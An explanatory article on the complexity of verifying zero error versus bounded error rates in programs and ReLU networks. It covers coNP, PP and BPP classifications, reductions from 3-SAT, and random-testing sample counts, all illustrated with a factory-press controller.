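# Verifying zero error versus small error: the computational complexity of safety checks with and without a tolerance

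## What is the difference between checking for zero error and checking for small error?

In computer science, verification means establishing that a system meets a written requirement. A safety requirement can forbid failure outright or tolerate it on a small fraction of inputs, for example one in a million. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that people who design neural networks often make only the weaker claim that the system has the desired property with high probability but not always.

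The claim that an error rate stays under a limit is weaker than the claim that there are no errors, and it is sometimes easier to check. But deciding exactly whether the rate stays under the limit is, as far as anyone knows, harder than deciding whether there are any errors at all. If the limit is small enough, the two questions are the same. Complexity theory, which sorts computational problems by the time and memory they take, has a separate class for each case.

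### A press with three input bits

Take the controller of a factory press. It reads three bits: $g$ is 1 if the safety guard is closed, $s$ is 1 if the start button is down, and $h$ is 1 if a sensor detects a hand under the press. The press moves according to the rule

move = $s$ AND ($g$ OR NOT $h$).

The programmer assumed that a closed guard keeps hands out, so the program ignores the hand sensor when the guard is closed. The safety property is that the press never moves while $h$ is 1.

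There are eight possible inputs, written in the order $(g, s, h)$. The press moves on (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and stays still on the other five. An input is unsafe if the output on it breaks the safety property. Only (1,1,1) is unsafe, because the press moves with a hand underneath.

The error rate, written $p$, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution is unsafe. If all eight inputs are equally likely, $p$ is 1/8. If the guard is closed half the time, the button is down half the time and a hand is present one time in a hundred, all independently, $p$ for the same program is 1/400. If a mechanical interlock stops the guard from closing on a hand, $p$ is 0, although the faulty line is still in the code. So "$p$ is 0" and "no unsafe input exists" mean the same thing only when every input has a probability above zero. This is true of uniformly random bits but not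 of real-valued inputs, because a single point on a continuous scale normally has probability 0.

Baluta and colleagues set up the general case the same way. They express the network and the property as one logical formula over $n$ input bits, count the inputs that make it true, and divide by $2^n$. This weights all inputs equally; they leave other distributions to future work.

All of this rests on three assumptions. The first is that someone has written down the safety property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form, which requires the output to lie in one specified set whenever the input lies in another. Writing the property down is simple for a press but may be the hardest part for a general-purpose AI system, and *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) treats it as a separate barrier.

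The system must also stay fixed. If its weights can drift or suffer faults, checking it is a different and apparently harder problem, even for networks that only add and multiply by constants (Wurm, 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*).

Finally, the system must halt on every input. A checker can then find the answer by running all $2^n$ inputs, so these checks are decidable. (Yao also states an undecidability theorem for checking safety mechanisms, but it cannot apply to systems of this kind.) The obstacle is running time, since with 300 input bits there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

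### Four questions about the error rate

The **zero-error question** is whether $p$ is exactly 0. For the press with uniform inputs the answer is no, and (1,1,1) proves it.

The **threshold question** is whether $p$ is at most some tolerance epsilon, and the checker must answer correctly however close $p$ is to epsilon. The press passes at a tolerance of 1/8 but fails at 0.12. One more unsafe input would have made it fail at 1/8 too, so in general the checker has to count the unsafe inputs exactly.

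The **gap question** uses two numbers, $a$ and a larger $b$. The checker must say whether $p$ is at most $a$ or at least $b$, and if $p$ falls in between, either answer is accepted. For the press, $p$ = 1/8. With $a$ = 1/100 and $b$ = 1/10, the only correct answer is "at least 1/10". With $a$ = 1/16 and $b$ = 1/4, $p$ falls in the gap, so either answer is correct. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem. Goldreich (2005), in *On Promise Problems*, defines one by sorting all instances into yes-instances, no-instances and instances on which the algorithm may do anything.

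The width of the gap between $a$ and $b$ matters a great deal. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1/8, checking the press is the same as checking for zero error, because a system with three uniform input bits cannot have an error rate strictly between 0 and 1/8. With $n$ bits, the same happens at $b = 1/2^n$.

The last task is to **estimate $p$**, with either additive or relative accuracy. With additive accuracy of 0.1, any answer for the press between 0.025 and 0.225 is correct. With additive accuracy of 0.2, the answer 0 is correct both for this press and for a perfect one. Relative accuracy is stricter about small numbers. An estimate within a factor of 1.5 must lie between 1/12 and 3/16, and an estimate of 0 is not within any factor of $p$ when $p$ is above 0. So anyone who can estimate $p$ to within a factor can also answer the zero-error question, which an additive estimate does not guarantee.

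Recent tools for neural networks sometimes return an interval instead of a single number. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions to compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. The threshold question is settled once the corresponding range for $p$ lies entirely on one side of the tolerance, and until then the tool has to keep refining the range.

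### What the checker can see

With black-box access a checker chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access it also sees the code or the weights.

Suppose a black-box tester tries every input to the press except (1,1,1) and finds no fault. The tester cannot distinguish the faulty controller from a correct one with the rule $s$ AND NOT $h$, because both give the same seven outputs. A white-box checker can set $h$ to 1 in the faulty rule, which leaves $s$ AND $g$, and immediately see that the press moves when $s$ and $g$ are both 1.

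Lower bounds for black-box testing are easy to prove and need no unproven assumption, because any list of tests that omits an input will pass some system that fails only on that input. This argument does not apply to a white-box checker, which can read the entire program. Checking for zero error is still hard in general for such a checker if, as conjectured, certain complexity classes differ.

### The classes, one question at a time

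An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system's description. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

**P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The zero-error question is in P for some restricted systems. Wurm gives the example of networks in which each unit just outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, when the network is checked against linear constraints.

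**NP** is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does an unsafe input exist?" is in NP because the unsafe input is itself the proof, and it can be checked by running the system once. The zero-error question asks the opposite, whether the system has no unsafe inputs. It belongs to **coNP**, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof. A "yes" answer, meaning that the system is perfectly safe, has no obvious short proof.

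**RP** and **BPP** allow the algorithm to make random choices. In RP, a "yes" answer is always right, but when the correct answer is "yes", the algorithm may wrongly say "no" with probability at most 1/2. The gap question between $p$ = 0 and $p$ of at least 1/2, with "faulty" as the "yes" answer, meets these conditions, because one random test finds an unsafe input at least half the time if the system is faulty and never raises a false alarm. Random testing also works for much smaller error rates. Goldreich notes that if at least one in $n$ of the assignments satisfies a formula with $n$ variables, a number of random tries proportional to $n$ will find one.

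A BPP algorithm may err in both directions, as long as its answer is right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as desired. The gap question with $a$ above 0 is in BPP (strictly, the promise version of BPP), provided the gap is not too narrow. A standard version, given in *Lecture Notes 17* (Bun, 2023), is to decide whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least a fraction $t$ + 1/10 of its inputs or on at most $t$ − 1/10.

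Bun also shows that without the gap, a polynomial number of runs cannot always reveal whether a randomised program accepts with probability at least 2/3, because the true probability may fall short by an exponentially small amount. This threshold question belongs to **PP**, the class of problems that compare a number of solutions with a cut-off. PP is defined much like BPP, but without the margin around the cut-off.

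**#P** (read "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many inputs are unsafe, instead of yes-or-no problems. The press has one unsafe input. Knowing the exact count is enough to answer every question above.

The table gives the classes for a system that comes as a general Boolean circuit with $n$ uniform input bits.

| Question | Answer for the press | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
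| Is $p$ exactly 0? | No | coNP-complete | A solver could tell whether any logical formula is unsatisfiable |
| Is $p$ at most epsilon, with no gap? | Yes at 1/8, no at 0.12 | PP-complete | A single unsafe input can change the answer |
| Is $p$ at most $a$ or at least $b$, with $b - a$ at least 1/polynomial? | "At least 1/10" for 1/100 and 1/10 | BPP (promise version) | Random tests suffice |
| Is $p$ equal to 0 or at least $1/2^n$? | "At least 1/8" | coNP-complete | No system falls in the gap |
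| Estimate $p$ to within ±0.1 | 0.025 to 0.225 | Randomised polynomial time | Random tests suffice |
| Estimate $p$ to within a factor of 1.5 | 1/12 to 3/16 | NP-hard | The estimate reveals whether $p$ is 0 |
| Count the unsafe inputs exactly | 1 | #P-complete | The count gives the number of solutions of any formula |

Writing the system or the property differently can change an entry. Wurm lists the zero-error check as coNP-complete for ReLU networks over the real numbers when the property is written as linear constraints. The units of a ReLU network output the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) cautions that complexity results over the reals may not hold for networks that run in finite-precision arithmetic, as deployed ones do. It finds that quantisation does not make the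 check easier, and that for some ways of writing the property the complexity class is the larger PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Reductions and completeness

The terms "hard" and "complete" in the table are defined using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every yes-instance of A into a yes-instance of B and every no-instance of A into a no-instance of B. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A by translating first, so if A is hard, B must be hard too.

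Wurm gives a short translation from the question of whether a network's output ever depends on a secret part of its input to the question of whether two networks compute the same function. It uses two copies of the network that share the public inputs but have separate secret inputs. The output ignores the secret exactly when the copies always agree. In the press example, the hand sensor is the secret. With the guard open and the button down, a copy that reads $h$ = 0 moves the press and a copy that reads $h$ = 1 keeps it still, so the output does depend on the sensor. The bug is that the copies never disagree when the guard is closed, which means the output then ignores the sensor.

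A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding 300 mutual friends in a social network, colouring a map with three colours and satisfying a logical formula are all NP-complete. Lance Fortnow explains in his primer in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that either all such problems have fast algorithms or none of them does. A reduction between counting problems must also keep track of the number of solutions, and commonly does so by preserving it. Baluta and colleagues construct such a reduction from formulas to binarised neural networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, and so prove that counting the inputs on which such a network has a given property is #P-hard.

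Completeness is evidence that a problem is hard, but it does not prove a running time. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for #P either. The evidence for *exponential* time weakened in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that decides 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, and counts its solutions in less than exponential time. OpenAI had announced a similar result. Yao writes that safety verification "requires exponential time and is coNP-complete", but coNP-completeness does not imply that it requires exponential time.

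OpenAI's algorithm is of limited help for verification. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it brings nothing new for problems whose translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The usual translation of a program adds about one variable per logic gate, so the algorithm probably doesn't help with checking a large program that has few input bits.

### Three quantities called epsilon

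Papers on safe or robust networks use the letter epsilon for at least three different things, so readers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about another.

Epsilon can mean the tolerance, which is the fraction of inputs that may be unsafe, or the radius of a perturbation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses it as the radius in the requirement that the network's classification stay the same at every point within that distance of a given input. A larger tolerance makes a requirement looser, while a larger radius makes it stricter. In the press example, a hand is present at (0,0,1) and nothing else is on. Flipping any one bit leaves the press safe, but flipping two can produce the unsafe input (1,1,1). The press therefore passes at radius 1 and fails at radius 2, although the fraction of unsafe inputs, $p$, is 1/8 in both cases.

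Yao uses epsilon in both senses in consecutive definitions. "Alignment error" is the fraction of inputs on which a policy acts unsafely. "Epsilon-robust safety" requires safe output at every input and at every point within epsilon of it. Those nearby points are themselves inputs, so the requirement already covers them and the radius makes no difference. Robust safety is therefore the zero-error requirement, and a proof that it is hard to check would not establish how hard it is to check safety with a tolerance.

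The third epsilon is the accuracy of an output value. Suppose the controller set a speed instead of giving a yes or no, and on (1,1,1) the press moved at one millimetre per second. Under a property that allows up to two millimetres per second, that input would be safe, and $p$ would drop from 1/8 to 0 with no change to the program. This kind of tolerance does not necessarily make checking easier. Deciding whether a ReLU network's output is *exactly* independent of a secret input is coNP-complete. Engineers want to know whether the output depends appreciably on the secret, and Wurm places that problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes with NP and coNP on its first level. With the error rate, by contrast, a wide enough gap turns a coNP problem into one that random testing can handle.

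Baluta and colleagues use epsilon in another sense, to mean the relative accuracy of their estimated count. An epsilon of 0.5 allows their estimate to be off by a factor of 1.5, whereas a tolerance of 0.5 would allow the system to fail on half its inputs.

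## Why is it hard to prove that the error rate is exactly zero?

A system can be built to make errors on exactly the inputs that make a given logical formula false, so its error rate $p$ is 0 exactly when the formula is always true. A fast general method for deciding whether $p$ is 0 would therefore give us a fast way to decide whether any formula is always true. Nobody has found one in more than fifty years of trying.

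### From a formula to a system

Any formula $F$ over $n$ true-or-false variables can be turned into a program that reads $n$ bits and outputs 1 if they make $F$ true and 0 otherwise. Writing this program takes hardly longer than copying out $F$. The safety property is that the output is always 1, so the unsafe inputs are exactly those that make $F$ false. With uniformly random inputs, the error rate $p$ is 0 if $F$ is always true and at least $1/2^n$ otherwise.

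Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so by this translation, deciding whether the error rate is exactly zero is coNP-hard for any kind of system that can evaluate formulas.

Most papers work with the negation of $F$, written $\varphi$. The formula $F$ is always true exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution, meaning no assignment that makes $\varphi$ true. The system's unsafe inputs are then exactly the solutions of $\varphi$. By convention, $\varphi$ is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an OR of at most three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a list has a solution.

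The press controller fits this format. It is unsafe when it moves while a hand is present, which gives three clauses:

- $s$
- $g$ OR NOT $h$
- $h$

All three hold only at (1,1,1), the one unsafe input.

### A ReLU network that counts clauses

A neural network can also encode a formula, though this is less obvious because the network computes with real numbers and its output changes continuously. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021) worked out the complexity of verifying ReLU networks, and Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is hard even for very simple networks. Wurm gives a compact construction in which the network counts how many of the formula's clauses its input satisfies.

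The first layer turns each input $z$ into two numbers, one for the variable and one for its negation:

$$\alpha = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1), \qquad \bar\alpha = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

The first number stays at 0 until $z$ passes 1/2, then rises to 1 at $z$ = 1 and stays there. The second stays at 0 until $z$ drops below 1/2, then rises to 1 at $z$ = 0 and stays there as $z$ decreases further. The pair is therefore (1, 0) when $z$ is 1 and (0, 1) when $z$ is 0.

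For each clause, the second layer adds the values of its literals to get a sum $t$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$, which caps the sum at 1. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the result is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds these results to give $M$, the number of satisfied clauses. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network needs $4n + 2m + 1$ units besides its inputs.

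One more unit turns the count into an alarm:

$$V = \mathrm{ReLU}(M - (m - 1)).$$

$V$ is 1 if all $m$ clauses hold and 0 if even one of them fails. The safety property is that $V$ is always 0. For the press, with three variables and three clauses, the network has 20 units, and it gives these values:

| Input $(g, s, h)$ | $s$ | $g$ OR NOT $h$ | $h$ | $M$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
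| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter because the network accepts any real numbers. If some fractional input could make $V$ nonzero when $\varphi$ has no solution, the translation would fail. Wurm rules this out by rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals had the value 0 before rounding too, so the clause added nothing to $M$. Every other clause adds at most 1. So $M$ is never larger on a real input than on the 0-1 input it rounds to, and $V$ is 0 on all real inputs exactly when $\varphi$ has no solution.

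With real inputs, $p$ can be 0 even though an unsafe input exists, but this can't happen for this network. Suppose each coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1. $V$ is positive on a cube with side $1/(2m)$ around each solution, so $p$ is above 0 if the formula has a solution. Every unsafe point rounds to a solution, so if there is only one solution, $p$ is at most $1/2^n$.

The check also belongs to coNP, but this is harder to show with real inputs because an unsafe input might have coordinates with infinitely many digits. A proof that the answer is "no" therefore lists the active units (those with a positive sum) instead of the input. Once these are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds an unsafe input quickly. Verification researchers have proved this result many times, and Wurm points out that it is a special case of a theorem Eduardo Sontag published in 1985.

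Exact checking is also coNP-complete for a requirement that regulators impose on credit scoring: a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows this with the same $V$, adding a risk factor $t$ between 0 and 1 and setting the score to $\mathrm{ReLU}(V - t)$. If $V$ is always 0, the score is always 0 and never falls. If $V$ reaches 1 at some input, raising $t$ from 0 to 1 there lowers the score from 1 to 0.

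### One unsafe input among $2^n$

Random tests soon find an unsafe input when there are many, so the difficulty comes from systems with few or none. Knowing in advance that a system has at most one unsafe input doesn't make checking it much easier. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in *NP Is as Easy as Detecting Unique Solutions* (1986) that distinguishing formulas with no solution from those with exactly one is as hard as general satisfiability, under reductions that may use random choices.

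Random parity constraints can thin out the solutions of a formula until, with luck, only one is left. Each constraint takes a random subset of the variables and requires the number of true variables in it to be even or odd, depending on a coin flip. Any given assignment meets the constraint with probability 1/2, independently of whether any other given assignment does. For example, "$x$ OR $y$" has three solutions, and requiring an even number of $x$ and $y$ to be true leaves only $x = y = 1$.

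Suppose $\varphi$ has $N$ solutions and the algorithm adds $k$ such constraints. Each solution survives with probability $1/2^k$, so on average $q = N/2^k$ of them survive. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of solutions, and both members of a pair survive with probability $1/4^k$, so the expected number of surviving pairs is below $q^2/2$. The chance that at least one solution survives is therefore more than $q - q^2/2$, and the chance that two or more survive is less than $q^2/2$. This gives

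$$\Pr[\text{exactly one survives}] > q - q^2.$$

If $q$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, this is at least 3/16. The right $k$ depends on $N$, which is unknown, so the algorithm picks $k$ at random from the $n$ values from 2 to $n + 1$, one of which always works. Each try then succeeds with probability at least $3/(16n)$, and the probability that $20n$ tries all fail is less than 3%.

Suppose a fast checker is guaranteed to work only when a formula has no solutions or exactly one, and we run it on all $20n$ thinned-out formulas. If $\varphi$ has no solution, neither do they, because a constraint can only remove solutions, so the checker answers "none" every time. If $\varphi$ has a solution, at least one of the formulas very probably has exactly one, and the checker answers "one" for it. We can therefore conclude that $\varphi$ has a solution if any answer is "one". The checker may give either answer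 for a formula with several solutions, but "one" leads to the right conclusion about $\varphi$, and "none" doesn't change the answers for the other formulas. Such a checker would let us solve every problem in NP in randomised polynomial time.

(The parity constraints have to become clauses of three literals, which takes some extra variables. The original variables determine their values, so a formula with one solution still has one solution.)

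The same holds for systems, through Wurm's construction or the plain program above. If one system is perfect and another fails on a single input out of $2^n$, a checker who can read every line of code or every weight still has no fast general way to tell them apart, unless all of NP is easy for randomised algorithms. This is a worst-case result. Wurm also cites a cryptographic result that, under standard assumptions, some rare failures cannot be detected by any efficient method, even one that reads the weights.

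### Four units per layer

Wurm's network has a wide first layer, with four units for every variable. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that narrow networks are little or no easier to check. The zero-error question is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks that take one real number between 0 and 1 as input and have four units in each hidden layer.

The proof encodes a whole assignment in the digits of one number. In base 4, each variable gets the digit 1 if it is true and 3 if it is false. The press input (1,1,1) becomes 0.111 in base 4, which is 21/64, and (1,1,0) becomes 0.113, or 23/64. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid codes, in which the network's output can change gradually. With ordinary binary digits, reading the first digit would require a jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2, which a ReLU network cannot produce. The network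 takes the clauses one at a time, reads the digits and records which clauses fail. It gets deeper as the formula grows, by about $mn$ layers, but no wider.

Most real numbers are not valid codes, though, and one of them might fool the network. Bournez and colleagues therefore test the input with a function that strips off one digit at a time:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 4x - 1 & \text{if } \tfrac14 \le x < \tfrac12 \quad\text{(first digit 1)} \\ 4x - 3 & \text{if } \tfrac34 \le x \le 1 \quad\text{(first digit 3)} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

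An input with a wrong digit goes to 1 and stays there, because $F(1) = 1$. After $n$ rounds, the result is 0 for exactly the $2^n$ valid codes. This $F$ also has jumps, which the network replaces with very steep ramps. The ramps let through a few false codes, all extremely close to valid shorter ones, and a filter in the next stage repairs them. One of the four units carries the test result to the end, where the network adds it to the number of failed clauses. The output is 0 at the code of any solution of $\varphi$, and if $\varphi$ has no solution, the output is at least 1/2 on the whole interval.

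The results by width are:

| Units per hidden layer | Checked only on the $2^n$ valid codes | Checked on all reals from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | coNP-complete | Open |
| 4 or more | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The check is easy for a network of width 1 because the network can only compute a function that never changes direction. With $L$ layers, the function has at most $2L + 2$ straight pieces, and a checker can go through them all.

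Nobody would deploy the width-4 networks in this proof, because their ramps are too narrow. Each ramp has width $4^{-(m^2 + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)}$, which is $2^{-76}$ for the press and about $2^{-481{,}000}$ for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about $2^{-1074}$. The theorem assumes exact fractions, so we can conclude little from it about narrow networks that run on ordinary hardware. Wurm's wide network doesn't have this problem, since its weights and biases are all small multiples of 1/2.

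Bournez and colleagues also consider approximate answers about the output, which are no easier to get. For any small constant $\eta$ above 0, it is NP-hard to tell a width-4 network whose lowest output is 0 from one whose output never falls below $(1/8 - \eta)m$. This follows from Johan Håstad's theorem (2001) that it is NP-hard to tell formulas with a solution from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. The gap can hardly be wider, because a random assignment fails a clause with three different variables one time in eight, so some assignment always fails at most $m/8$ of the clauses.

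Estimating the lowest output is thus NP-hard even if the estimate may be off by a constant fraction of $m$. This tolerance applies to the output value, not to the fraction of inputs that produce low outputs, so the result leaves open how hard it is to check an error rate with a tolerance.

### Random noise on the weights

All these networks have carefully chosen weights. The hard cases may depend on exact coincidences among those weights, and a little noise might make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is very slow on some contrived problems but fast on average after small random changes to their numbers. Theorists call the study of such effects smoothed analysis.

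*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks. An adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives its own Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005. A verifier must decide whether the noisy network ever exceeds an output threshold. The verifier must be sound and complete, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe system and always reaches the right verdict given enough time. If such a verifier ran in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary might choose, NP would lie in BPP. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each hidden unit and weights between −1 and 1.

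Wurm's network could not prove this. Its safe and unsafe versions differ by a single clause, and small errors in thousands of weights can easily add up to more than that. Soltanalian starts instead from formulas in which either some assignment satisfies all $m$ clauses or every assignment fails at least $m/10$ of them. Håstad's theorem makes these two kinds hard to tell apart. The network's highest output is

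$$\frac{m - u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment fails. That is $m/3$ for the first kind of formula and at most $3m/10$ for the second. The threshold sits halfway between, at $19m/60$, which leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.0167m$, on either side.

The noise shifts the output by an amount that also grows in proportion to $m$, but its expected value is below $0.015m$. Large deviations from the average are very unlikely when so many independent errors add up, and the probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$. Soltanalian assumes at least 64 clauses, which makes this probability less than 0.0004. A fast verifier for the noisy network would therefore almost always solve the original formula.

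The theorem lets an adversary pick the worst possible starting network, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to check. In the networks it uses, every assignment that fails fewer than $m/20$ clauses is unsafe, so a network with one unsafe input usually has many. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether noise of this size makes it easier to check a network with only one unsafe input among $2^n$.

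### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these results gives a running time. Trying all assignments to $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm, published by Monien and Speckenmeyer in 1985, that reduces this to about $1.618^n$ for 3-SAT. For 300 variables, that is about $2^{208}$ steps instead of $2^{300}$. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but it stayed above 1.

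In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant $c$ above 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables in $2^{cn}$ steps. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time such as $2^{\sqrt n}$. If ETH is true, the translations above imply that some zero-error checks also take exponential time.

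The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own a day later. An internal Claude model had found Anthropic's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both algorithms are deterministic, and because they count solutions, they can also count unsafe inputs. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

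$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$, but that is enough to refute ETH. If $n = 2^{100}$ and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, then $\sqrt{\log n}$ is 10 and $\log\log n$ is about 6.6, so even at this size the algorithm reduces the exponent by only about a third.

The algorithm in OpenAI's paper saves no work over exhaustive search on formulas of any size that could occur in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops trying every assignment. The better of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The other version is an exhaustive search up to $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

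*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older methods. This size is still far out of reach, but for formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the analysis lower it from $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. For 3-SAT in general, it stays at around $2^{8.6 \cdot 10^9}$ variables.

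The algorithm writes the number of solutions as one enormous sum over a set of linked tables, splits the sum into parts that are easy to compute, merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each round lowers the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of tables needed, so even a few rounds require an astronomical number. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a class that includes this one can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, however well it is tuned.

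### From a system back to a formula

Even a practical version of these algorithms might not speed up verification, because the usual translation of a system into a formula adds a variable for every logic gate. For the press, the gates are

$$u = g \text{ OR NOT } h, \qquad v = s \text{ AND } u, \qquad w = v \text{ AND } h.$$

Three clauses tie each gate's variable to its inputs. For $u$, they are (NOT $g$ OR $u$), ($h$ OR $u$) and ($g$ OR NOT $h$ OR NOT $u$). The last clause, $w$, requires the press to move while a hand is present. The formula has six variables, although the press has only three inputs. Brunner and colleagues use the same encoding and note that it preserves the number of solutions, because the inputs determine the value of every gate.

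Encoding a neural network as a 3-SAT formula takes at least one variable per unit, and usually many more, because in finite-precision arithmetic each unit's value takes several bits and the additions and multiplications require more gates. The new bound therefore depends on the size of the network, whereas the time for exhaustive testing depends on the number of inputs. Over the real numbers, the formula is about as long as the network, but as Wurm shows, it consists of linear equations and inequalities, which a 3-SAT algorithm cannot handle directly.

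A classifier that reads 784 black-or-white pixels and compiles to 100,000 gates can be checked on every possible image in $2^{784}$ runs. The formula has 100,784 variables, so the new bound is roughly $2^{100{,}000}$ steps, even with a hidden constant of 1. The new bound could help only with systems that have nearly as many inputs as gates. Far fewer extra variables are enough to cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports this for problems in which the solution must be a connected part of a graph, where the natural encoding uses about $n \log n$ variables for $n$ vertices instead of $n$.

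An older and weaker hypothesis can replace ETH for most purposes. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is the conjecture that no algorithm decides formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-c}}$ steps, for any constant $c$ above 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent still grows faster than $n$ to any fixed power below 1, such as $n^{0.99}$. Brunner and colleagues prove that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

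Their theorem applies to Wurm's construction, which turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network whose size is proportional to $n + m$. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can answer the zero-error question for every ReLU network of size $L$ in $2^{L^{0.99}}$ steps, so the check would take almost exponential time in the worst case. This is close to what people believed before October 2026.

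That bound is also conditional, because it assumes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which implies that P and NP are different. Nobody has proved that they are. If they are equal, the zero-error question has a polynomial-time algorithm, and none of the hardness results in this section would show that the question is intractable.

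## How many tests separate zero error from an error rate above the tolerance?

About 3/epsilon random tests are enough to tell a perfect system from one with an error rate of epsilon or more, at 95% confidence. This holds for systems of any size and kind, because the tester only has to run the system, not analyse it. If the tester sees only outputs, the number of tests must grow in proportion to 1/epsilon.

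### A run of safe tests

The tester first chooses the tolerance, epsilon (written $\varepsilon$ in formulas), and an acceptable risk, $\delta$, of passing a system whose error rate is epsilon or more. The tester then draws inputs at random from the stated distribution, runs the system on each, and rejects the system at the first unsafe input. After

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

safe inputs in a row, the tester accepts it.

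The formula follows from the chance that a bad system survives. If the error rate is $p$, one random input is safe with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent inputs are all safe with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is at least epsilon, then

$$(1-p)^N \le (1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N},$$

where the last step holds because $1-x$ is never larger than $e^{-x}$. The right-hand side equals $\delta$ for the $N$ given above. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is very nearly 3, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

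| Tolerance | Safe tests needed at 95% confidence | Safe tests needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,995,733 | 4,605,171 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 2,995,732,274 | 4,605,170,186 |

Extra confidence is cheap: going from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many tests again. A smaller tolerance is expensive, because dividing it by ten multiplies the tests by ten. At one test per second, the 3 billion tests for a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ would take 95 years. (Safety standards often set limits per hour of operation, which turns these counts into test hours.)

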